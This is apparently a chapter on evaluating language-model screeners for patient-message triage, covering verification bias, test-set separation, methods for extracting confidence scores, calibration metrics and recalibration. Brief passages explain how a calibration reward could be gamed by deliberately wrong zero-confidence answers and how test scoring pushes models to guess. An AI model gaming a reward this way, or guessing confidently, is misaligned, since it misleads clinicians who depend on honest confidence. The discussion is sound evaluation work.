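Labels collected from daily work can overstate a screener's sensitivity, because nurses routinely read only the messages it flags. In the worked example, they find 900 urgent messages this way, while the screener clears another 100. If only 10 of those 100 come to light, through complaints or emergency visits, the service would calculate a sensitivity of 900 out of 910, or 99%, when the true figure is 90%. This error is called verification bias, and it grows when fewer of the misses are discovered.

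*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Counting only people who had biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%. But if the biopsied people are typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

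When the biopsies find few missed cancers, a difference of one or two changes the corrected sensitivity a lot. It would be 77% with 2 missed cancers instead of 5, 87% with 1, and 100% with none. The correction also assumes that doctors chose whom to biopsy on the basis of the scan alone. If they picked people with normal scans who worried them for other reasons, the rate of 5 in 40 would be too high for the rest, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. The health service can avoid this selection problem by having experts read a random sample of cleared messages.

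Using a weaker check for cleared cases creates a related problem. If a nurse reviews the flagged messages but the cleared ones are counted as correct unless someone complains, the two groups have different reference standards. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, this can bias the results in either direction. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that both kinds of incomplete checking affect accuracy estimates. The biases it examined generally affected sensitivity, the figure that matters most in screening, more than specificity.

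### Keeping the test separate

Operators usually try several models, prompts and thresholds on a set of labelled cases, called the tuning set, before settling on one option. The final measurement needs a test set of labelled cases that played no part in those choices, because the option that scores best on a given set usually does so partly by chance.

In Roberts's study, the best of 23 models matched the panel on 18 of the 20 referrals. If all 23 had a true accuracy of 80% and made unrelated errors, each would have a 21% chance of getting at least 18 right, and at least one would almost certainly do so. Real models tend to err on the same cases, so chance inflates the top score less in practice, but a service that chose the top model would still need new referrals to measure its accuracy. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results inflates measured performance in the same way, and Pavlou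 and colleagues warn that this effect is worst in small studies.

The service should put all messages from one patient in the same set, since a follow-up message can repeat most of an earlier one. It could also tune on older messages and test on newer ones, which is closer to how it will use the screener.

A model may also have seen the test cases and their answers during training. McKinney and colleagues point out that this is a risk with published case reports, and that public benchmarks can end up in training data. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders often can't rule this out. Roberts couldn't rule it out even for newly written referrals, since similar ones may have appeared elsewhere. Unpublished local messages written after the model's release are the safest choice.

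### Freezing what is tested

Roberts also shows how much accuracy depends on the prompt. Each model sorted each referral three times under a short prompt and three times under a longer one. The longer prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave typical conditions for four of the five categories, and told the model to ignore pain and make patients wait as long as was safe. The standard deviation of accuracy across the 23 models was about 12 percentage points under the short prompt and about 5 under the longer one, mostly because the weaker models improved. Larger models were more accurate only under the short prompt. Some models still under-triaged referrals under the longer one.

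Seventeen of the 20 referrals shared a broad diagnostic concept with an example in the longer prompt. Roberts argues that the examples can't have given away the answers, because in five cases the closest example pointed to the wrong category. That rules out copying as a full explanation, but the examples may still have helped in the other cases.

A miss rate applies only to the model version, prompt, settings, answer format and threshold that were tested. McKinney and colleagues advise using a locked version, fixing the settings, and starting a fresh session for each case so that earlier cases can't influence later ones. They also recommend repeated runs, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. Roberts counted a referral as correct if at least two of the three runs matched the panel. A service that runs the model only once per referral should test it that way, because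 results based on three runs don't measure the accuracy of a single run.

### SciLitBench

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, apply many of these precautions to screening papers for a systematic review. They labelled 2,000 titles and abstracts by hand, 52 of them relevant. They kept 1,800 for evaluation and used the rest for development and to supply examples for prompts. They published this split and the prompts, and tested 22 models whose weights anyone can download and keep, so that others can rerun the same systems later. Stating what to include in the prompt raised the average F2 score by 17%, and adding what to exclude brought the gain to 28.8%. (F2 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and gives more weight to sensitivity.)

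The benchmark also shows that evaluating a system on the cases used to tune it can overstate its sensitivity. Zabaleta and Lin combined the votes of several model set-ups and chose the most precise combination that found every relevant paper among the 1,800. They then ran it on the other 40,981 records. It flagged 4,165, of which they judged 1,767 relevant, and cleared 36,816. When they read a random 500 of the cleared records, they found 2 relevant papers. That rate implies about 147 missed papers among all the cleared records and a sensitivity of about 92%, compared with 100% on the cases used to choose the combination. Because the sample contained only two misses, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 77% to 99%.

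Only 2.6% of the first 2,000 records were relevant, but at least 4.3% of the rest were, a larger gap than chance would normally produce. The first sample may have been atypical, or the reviewers may have been more willing to label a paper relevant when they knew the models had flagged it. A check of 250 labels 8 to 12 weeks later found 99.6% agreement, but it compared the annotators with their own earlier decisions, so it doesn't show whether independent reviewers would agree.

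Zabaleta and Lin publish the cleared records as "silver" exclusions to distinguish them from labels that a person has checked. If someone used the silver exclusions as a reference standard, a better screener that found relevant papers among them would appear to be raising false alarms.

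## Getting a confidence score from a language model

A service can use labelled cases to check whether a screener's confidence scores are reliable, but it first needs a way to get the scores. The five main methods need different kinds of access to the model.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer tokens | Token probabilities, which some providers withhold | None |
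| Asking the model for a number | Text output only | A few words, or a second request |
| Sampling several answers | Text output only | Often 10 to 20 runs per case instead of one |
| Classifier on internal activations | The model's weights | Labelled cases to train it, then almost none |
| Model built to return probabilities | A specialised model | Labelled cases, if the operator has to train it |

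### Probabilities of the answer tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, then picks one. If the prompt asks for a one-word label, the operator can read the probabilities at the point where the label goes.

Suppose a patient writes that one arm has felt heavy since the morning, perhaps from sleeping on it. The model gives "routine" a probability of 0.90, "urgent" 0.06, and all other tokens combined 0.04. The score for urgency excludes the other tokens, so it is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.90), or about 6%. The model would almost always answer "routine", but a service with a threshold of 1% would flag the message. If a label is several tokens long, the operator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens.

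Token probabilities work less well as a confidence score for longer answers, because the model spreads its probability over many ways of writing the same thing. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on long-form answers to 1,810 exam questions from 11 clinical specialties. Two scores based on token probabilities had poor calibration and discrimination for most models.

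Written reasoning causes another problem because it usually determines the answer before the model reaches the label. The label then gets a probability near 1, even if the reasoning could easily have led to a different one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a small model that reasoned before answering questions about a set of paragraphs. The calibration error of its answer-token probabilities, meaning the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.36. Yet these scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method in that test (area under the curve 0.72), so an operator could still have used them with a threshold chosen from labelled cases.

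### Asking for a number

The operator can also add a line to the prompt, such as "Give the probability, from 0 to 100, that this message is urgent." This works with any model. Asking "How confident are you?" would instead give the probability that the answer is right.

A language model generates its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its text, so nothing in the method ties the number to how often the model is right. In practice, the numbers tend to cluster at high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from three open-weight models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence below 0.5, and even the wrong answers mostly had high scores.

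When a model's scores bunch at a few values, an operator has fewer places to put a threshold. If a model gives exactly 5% to 30,000 of the health service's 100,000 messages, the service must either flag all 30,000 or clear them all. Coarse labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" make this worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to report its confidence in those three words, the area under the curve on mathematics questions was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when it used percentages.

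Asking a model for several possible answers, with a probability for each, can improve calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking GPT-4 for four candidate answers to science questions, instead of one, cut its calibration error from 0.20 to 0.06. In triage, the equivalent is to ask for a probability for every urgency level. The operator can then add up the probabilities of the levels that count as urgent.

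### Sampling several answers

If the model's settings allow some randomness, the operator can run the same message several times and count the answers. If 7 of 10 runs return "urgent", the score is 0.7.

Counting is harder when the answers are free text, because two answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample about ten answers and use a language model or a specialised tool to check whether each answer implies the other. If so, the two go into the same group. They then measure how spread out the answers are over the groups. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

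H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose the operator asks the model ten times what the patient with the heavy arm should do. Six answers mean "see a clinician today", three mean "book a routine appointment" and one means "call an ambulance". The entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.3. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 3.3 if they all meant something different. If the answers weren't grouped by meaning, ten different wordings of the same advice would also score 3.3.

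Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average area under the curve of 0.79. The alternatives, including entropy without grouping answers by meaning and a classifier on the model's activations, reached about 0.69 to 0.70. Testoni and Calixto also found that semantic entropy was the best of the four scores they compared on clinical questions, even for small models.

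Sampling can't detect errors that the model makes every time, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. If a model consistently classifies a heavy arm after sleep as harmless, all ten runs give the same answer and the entropy is 0. These may be the most dangerous misses in screening, since the score gives no reason to look again.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its answer, not how likely the case is to be positive. A message that gets "urgent" in nine of ten runs has the same entropy as one that gets it in one of ten, so a screener should instead use the share of runs that return "urgent". But ten runs are too few for a low threshold. If the model would return "urgent" for a message 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten runs will, giving a score of 0. A service with a threshold of 1% would need hundreds of runs per message to tell 2% from 0.5%. Token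 probabilities can express such a difference in a single run, though they may not be accurate.

### A classifier on the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which encode what it has read and written so far. An operator with access to the model's weights can save these numbers for a set of labelled cases and train a small classifier on them. The usual choice is logistic regression:

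score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations for one case, usually from the model's last layer. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels. The score estimates the probability that a message is urgent if the labels record urgency, or that the model's answer is right if they record correctness.

These classifiers take little compute to run but can fail on unfamiliar cases. Damani and colleagues trained one to predict whether their model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.10 on questions like those it had trained on, but averaged 0.38 over six other question sets. Its discrimination was close to chance in both cases. They also trained a second language model for the same job, which took much more compute. Its calibration error was 0.07 on the familiar kind of question and 0.24 on the other sets. Farquhar and colleagues also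 found that their classifier did worse when it was trained on a different question set from the one it was tested on.

A health service that trained a classifier on messages from adults would therefore have to test it again before using it on messages about children. It would also have to retrain the classifier whenever it changed the underlying model, because a new model has different activations.

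### Models built to return probabilities

Some recent models skip the text and return a probability for each option the operator names. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, built one for medical images, following the design of a more general model called Jev. The operator lists the options after the question, and a marker follows each one. The model reads the image, the question and the options together. A small added component then turns the activations at each marker into a number z, and the probability of option k is

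p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

so the probabilities of all the options add up to 1. During training, the penalty for each case depends directly on the probability that the model gave to the right option. A model trained to write its answer learns only which words to produce.

Tang and Chen compared this design with the same base model trained to write its answers. They calculated the second model's probabilities from its tokens.

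| Task | Calibration error, written answers | Calibration error, OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the organ or tissue | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Heart and eye measurements | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The two models were about equally accurate, except that OmniMed-Jev was worse at counting cells. The comparison probably favors OmniMed-Jev somewhat, because it received more detailed training labels for each image and the other model's probabilities were reconstructed. The test images also came from the same sources as the training images, so the results don't show whether the calibration would hold at another hospital.

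Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the model has to favour some option even if none of them is right. When Tang and Chen removed the right option from the list, the model tended to pick a plausible runner-up. A triage list should therefore include an option for messages that contain too little information.

### How training changes confidence

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which is called pretraining. This tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If the tokens that a model rated at 80% came next only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce its prediction error, so training would tend to lower them.

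*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. The models could also propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions was good after pretraining but much worse after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Both findings come from models that have since been replaced.

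Asking models to state their confidence as a number seemed to recover some of the calibration lost in post-training. Tian and colleagues compared the stated numbers with the share of ten samples that gave the same answer, and found that the stated numbers often had about half the calibration error. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models were still overconfident when they stated a number.

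Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model optimised for such tests learns to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

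Their proposed solution is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering with a confidence of 80% then loses 1 point on average, while answering with 95% gains half a point. The arithmetic is the same as in the rule for choosing a screening threshold from the costs of errors.

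### Rewarding calibration

Developers can also change the reward that a model receives during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more likely. The usual reward for questions with a known answer is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, however confident it was. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

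reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81, but a wrong one with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

To see why this favours truthful numbers, suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q²

which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 0.9 earns 0.27 and stating 1 earns 0.20. A model that states its true chances earns p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

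The reward needs both parts. With only the squared-error penalty, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers and reporting a confidence of 0. Even with both parts, this strategy can score higher than an honest attempt if a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, replaces the squared error. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would then score about −0.19 on average, even with a truthful confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer would score 0.

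In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to answer questions from supplied paragraphs. Its calibration error was 0.37 with the usual reward and 0.03 with the new one. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On six other question sets, the usual reward raised the calibration error from 0.40 before training to 0.46, while the new one lowered it to 0.21. That is a large improvement, but a 21-point gap between confidence and accuracy is still far too big for a screener.

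Wang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the remaining error. They used the same reward to train a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics. Its calibration improved, but its confidence stayed bunched at a few high values. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, yet average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This happens because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels the model actually states. If a model states a confidence of 0.3 once in a thousand answers, training provides very little information about whether 0.3 would have been better than 0.9.

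Their remedy is to show the model examples across the whole range of confidence before the reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence. The target is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and a score for the answer itself, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target. This reduced the final calibration error from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions.

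A model's confidence can still be far from its accuracy on unfamiliar material. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, where it got only about 5% right. After training with the usual reward, its calibration error was 0.94, so it must have been nearly certain of almost every answer. Five versions of calibration training reduced the error to between 0.37 and 0.76.

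A score can also have a low calibration error and still be useless, as with the model that gave every message a 1% chance of being urgent. One model that Finlay and colleagues trained had a calibration error of only 0.02 on mathematics questions, but its area under the curve was 0.51, barely better than chance.

### Whether reasoning helps

Written reasoning before an answer might help a model detect its mistakes and lower its confidence, but the effect so far is small. Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, and its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing this analysis from the model trained with the calibration reward raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. The calibration reward therefore reduced the error much more than the analysis did.

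Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, reasoning moved their 7-billion-parameter model's confidence slightly in the right direction, up about 5 points when the answer was right and down about 4 points when it was wrong. In Testoni and Calixto's clinical test, the two reasoning models were not consistently better than ordinary ones at estimating uncertainty.

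The reasoning text can also sound more certain than the model is. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared how decisive the wording of each reasoning step sounded with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. Training models to reason did not alone make the wording match internal confidence better. The three estimates also disagreed with each other. For one model's reasoning on a set of expert questions, average confidence was 0.61 from token probabilities, 0.70 from repeated sampling, and 0.82 from a method that also used activations. A nurse who reads the reasoning behind a flag therefore shouldn't treat a decisive tone as evidence that the model is sure.

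### A comparison on medical cases

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with sampling. They took 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with images and a short history, and ran each 20 times through four models. Each run returned a diagnosis and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

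They also tried a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs give diagnosis A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The highest-scoring diagnosis becomes the answer. In the table, the first number in each cell is the area under the curve for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the second is the calibration error.

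| Score | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated in the first run | 0.53 / 0.21 | 0.72 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.60 / 0.47 |
| Share of runs with the top answer | 0.79 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.41 |
| Agreement based on entropy | 0.78 / 0.12 | 0.76 / 0.14 | 0.67 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.38 |
| Combined score | 0.83 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.10 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.63 / 0.36 |

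The clearest difference is for Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated number was almost useless while its agreement across runs was informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stated number discriminated slightly better than the combined score. With only 94 cases, most of the differences could be due to chance. GPT-5's 95% interval for the area, for example, is 0.61 to 0.83 with the first stated number and 0.67 to 0.87 with the combined score.

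Han and colleagues conclude that the combined score is the most reliable of the methods, but they devised it after collecting the data and say it needs testing on other cases. Its better calibration may also come simply from lower confidence, because multiplying two numbers that are at most 1 gives a result no higher than either of them. Lowering confidence would help any overconfident model, even if combining the scores added no information about which answers were wrong.

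The models also tended to repeat their mistakes, which limits how much sampling can help. Taking the most common of 20 answers significantly improved accuracy only for Claude, which went from 46 right answers to 52.

Repeated runs take time as well. One run of GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average, and 20 runs took about 29 minutes. Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough for stable results. Ten runs per message would increase the health service's total from 100,000 runs a year to a million. It could avoid most of the extra runs by repeating only the messages whose first score falls near the threshold.

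## Checking whether the confidence scores are calibrated

The service can check whether the scores are usable as probabilities. It can group labelled cases with similar scores, then compare the average score in each group with the share of cases that were positive.

Suppose the health service uses a model that gives each message a probability of being urgent, and experts have labelled the whole year's messages. If the service flags every message with a score of at least 0.2, the results match those of the screener in the worked example, which flags 900 urgent messages and clears 100.

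| Score | Messages | Average score | Urgent messages | Share urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 89,200 | 0.0005 | 100 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6,000 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3,000 | 0.5 | 180 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,200 | 0.7 | 240 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 600 | 0.9 | 360 | 0.60 |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with the average score of each band on the horizontal axis and the share of urgent messages on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the four upper bands fall far below it. Messages with scores around 0.5, for example, are urgent only 6% of the time. The messages in the lowest band, which the service clears, are about twice as likely to be urgent as their scores imply (0.0011 compared with 0.0005). That difference is too small to see on the chart, so the band appears to lie on the diagonal.

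### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between score and outcome, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |s_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in band b, N is the total number of cases, s_b is the band's average score and y_b is its share of positive cases. The bands in the table, from lowest to highest, contribute 0.0006, 0.0168, 0.0132, 0.0060 and 0.0018, so the ECE is about 0.038.

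The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between each case's score and its outcome:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²

where y_i is 1 if case i is positive and 0 if it is negative. Lower is better, and a model gets the best average result by stating its true probabilities. An urgent message with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, while one with a score of 0.3 adds 0.49. If every message has the average score of its band, the model in the table has a Brier score of 0.021.

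That Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because Brier scores depend on how common positive cases are. Giving every message a score of 0.01, regardless of its content, would produce a Brier score of 0.0099. The model's Brier score is more than twice as bad, even though the model ranks messages well, with an area under the curve of 0.93.

### What the averages hide

When positive cases are rare, ECE and the Brier score mostly reflect the negative cases. A model that gave every message a score of 0 would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.01, both better than those of the model in the table, but it would miss every urgent message.

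The error in the lowest band also has little effect on the ECE, adding less than 0.001. Based on the scores there, about 45 of the 89,200 messages that the service clears would be urgent, but 100 are. The service should therefore also compare the expected and actual numbers of urgent messages among those it clears.

The choice of bands can change the ECE as well. Suppose 1,000 messages have a score of 0.1 and another 1,000 have a score of 0.3, and 200 in each group are urgent. With a band for each group, both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. With one band for all 2,000, the average score and the share of urgent messages are both 0.2, so the ECE is 0.

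Very narrow bands have the opposite problem, because chance creates gaps when a band contains few cases. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten cases a score of 0.5, the share that turn out positive will differ from 0.5 by about 12 percentage points on average. Anyone who reports an ECE should say how many bands they used and how many cases each contained.

Neither measure penalises near-certain errors much more than fairly confident ones. Under the Brier score, a wrong answer costs 0.81 if its confidence was 0.9 and 0.98 if it was 0.99. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure that separates the two more sharply. It uses the same penalty as Kalai and colleagues' confidence target: a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, and an answer counts only if its confidence is at least t. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence s then earns

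s if it is right, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

A wrong answer loses 1.40 points at a confidence of 0.9 and 3.62 at 0.99. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE, 0.681 and 0.688. But Llama averaged −2.97 points and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more wrong answers with near-certainty.

Near-certain errors matter a great deal in triage. If the threshold is 1%, for example, every miss is an error made with more than 99% confidence.

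### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration uses labelled cases from the tuning set to replace each score with a better estimate of the probability. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve that has two adjustable numbers, A and B:

new score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(A × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + B))

The operator chooses the A and B that best predict the labels. *ConfTriage* (2026) applies this method to the confidence a language model states when judging whether a lung nodule is malignant.

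Temperature scaling is a simpler version that adjusts A and keeps B at 0. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), it removed most of the calibration error of two overconfident open-weight models on medical exam questions. Temperature scaling would not fix the scores in the table, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and only 6% of messages with that score are urgent.

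Platt scaling can correct the four upper bands of the table but not the lowest. With A = 1.44 and B = −2.75, the average scores of the upper bands become 1.9%, 6%, 18% and 60%, very close to the true shares. But the average score of the lowest band becomes about one in 900,000, even though one in 892 of its messages is urgent. A curve that fits the lowest and highest bands would instead give messages with a score of 0.5 a 23% chance of being urgent. Two adjustable numbers are too few for this model, and a curve that fits well overall may fit worst for the cleared messages.

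Isotonic regression finds the new scores that are closest to the outcomes, in squared error, while never falling as the old score rises. It does not assume any particular curve. Applied to the five bands, it replaces the average scores with the true shares, from 0.11% to 60%. If a band contained a smaller share of urgent messages than the band below it, the method would merge the two. The Brier score falls from 0.021 to 0.0072, which is now better than giving every message 1%. The ECE falls to zero on these cases, but the service would need a separate test set to estimate the error on new messages.

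Recalibrated scores can improve decisions. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the service should flag messages with at least a 4.8% chance of being urgent. With the original scores, it would flag the 6,000 messages in the band from 0.2 to 0.4, of which only 2% are urgent. With the recalibrated scores, it would clear them, missing another 120 urgent messages but avoiding 5,880 false alarms, which is better overall at that ratio.

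However, recalibration can't improve the ranking, because it never moves one message above another that had a higher score, though isotonic regression can create ties. In the table, the area under the curve stays at 0.93, and the 100 urgent messages in the lowest band stay at the bottom. To catch them, the service would have to flag more messages or use a better model.

Wu and colleagues' results illustrate this limit. Isotonic regression cut Llama 3.3's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.68 to 0.015 and raised its average from −2.97 points to 0.02, only slightly above the 0 a model would get by never answering. The recalibrated confidence scores correctly indicated that most of Llama's answers were wrong, but they were little help in finding the right ones.

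### How many labelled cases it takes

Recalibration can work with few cases if both outcomes are reasonably common. Wu and colleagues recalibrated gpt-oss-120b, which had an ECE of 0.64 on SimpleQA, using different numbers of labelled questions. Its ECE fell to 0.060 with 1,000 questions, 0.063 with 50, 0.137 with 25 and 0.239 with 10.

The model answered about 12% of these questions correctly, or about six in every 50. The health service would need to label about 600 random messages to find six urgent ones, and probably at most one of the six would come from the lowest band.

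The service can save work by sampling from each band separately. If it labels 200 messages from each of the four upper bands, it should find about 4, 12, 40 and 120 urgent ones. The lowest band needs far more labels. Suppose the service labels 8,920 messages from that band and finds the expected 10 urgent ones. The 95% interval for the share that are urgent then runs from 0.054% to 0.21%. The service would have to label almost 9,000 messages to establish that the model's average score of 0.05% in this band is too low.

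If the service instead uses the earlier sample of 200 urgent messages and 800 others, it has to weight the cases here too. Without weights, a band in which 2% of messages are urgent would appear to have about 34%.

### Frontier models on questions with fixed answers

Some recent models state sensible probabilities on multiple-choice questions. In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and asked them for the probability that their chosen answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times. One volunteer also answered them all, with internet access and a minute per question.

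| | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, even though all of them answered far more than a quarter of the questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, was the worst by a wide margin. Almost all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or above 80%.

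The two best models had slightly better Brier scores than the volunteer, but the volunteer had the lowest ECE. The models made up for worse calibration by answering more questions correctly. A comparison with one person is also weak evidence about people in general.

The mixture of questions probably helped the best models. The calculations were easy for most models, while any answer to a question about a kiosk in Madrid is obviously a guess. It is rarely so obvious that a patient's message contains too little information.

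The same model can be well calibrated on one set of questions and badly calibrated on another. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on SimpleQA. The models' ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.14 on MedQA but from 0.49 to 0.84 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1's ECE was 0.026 on MedQA and 0.527 on SimpleQA.

The calibration errors on MedQA are low partly because accuracy is high. DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of the questions correctly. A model with that accuracy would have an ECE of only 0.03 if it stated 95% confidence on every question, hard or easy.

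### Triage with too little information

*CARE-Bench* is a harder test because the right action is sometimes to ask a question. It recasts medical conversations and consultations as 500 cases in which the patient gives information in up to three steps. The cases contain 1,059 decision points, each with one of four correct actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. For example, if a patient has written only that they feel dizzy, the model should ask about other symptoms. When asking was the right action, prompted models did so in only 33.5% of their responses.

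GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and their labels. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases flagged during drafting, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. The labels therefore carry less authority than labels from a panel of physicians would.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used these cases to compare Jev, the model built to return probabilities, with four general-purpose models. The general-purpose models were asked for a probability for each action, with reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. The main test had 135 decision points from 62 cases. In the table, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four actions, so giving each action 25% would score 0.75. The ECE covers only the probability that the chosen action was right. The last row shows the scores from giving every case the same probabilities,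 based on how often each action occurred in other cases.

| | Brier score | ECE | Needs for more information recognised (of 37) | Urgent cases recognised (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.610 | 0.226 | 3 | 22 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.630 | 0.133 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.632 | 0.241 | 10 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.667 | 0.203 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.793 | 0.317 | 0 | 24 |
| Same probabilities for every case | 0.730 | 0.009 | 0 | 0 |

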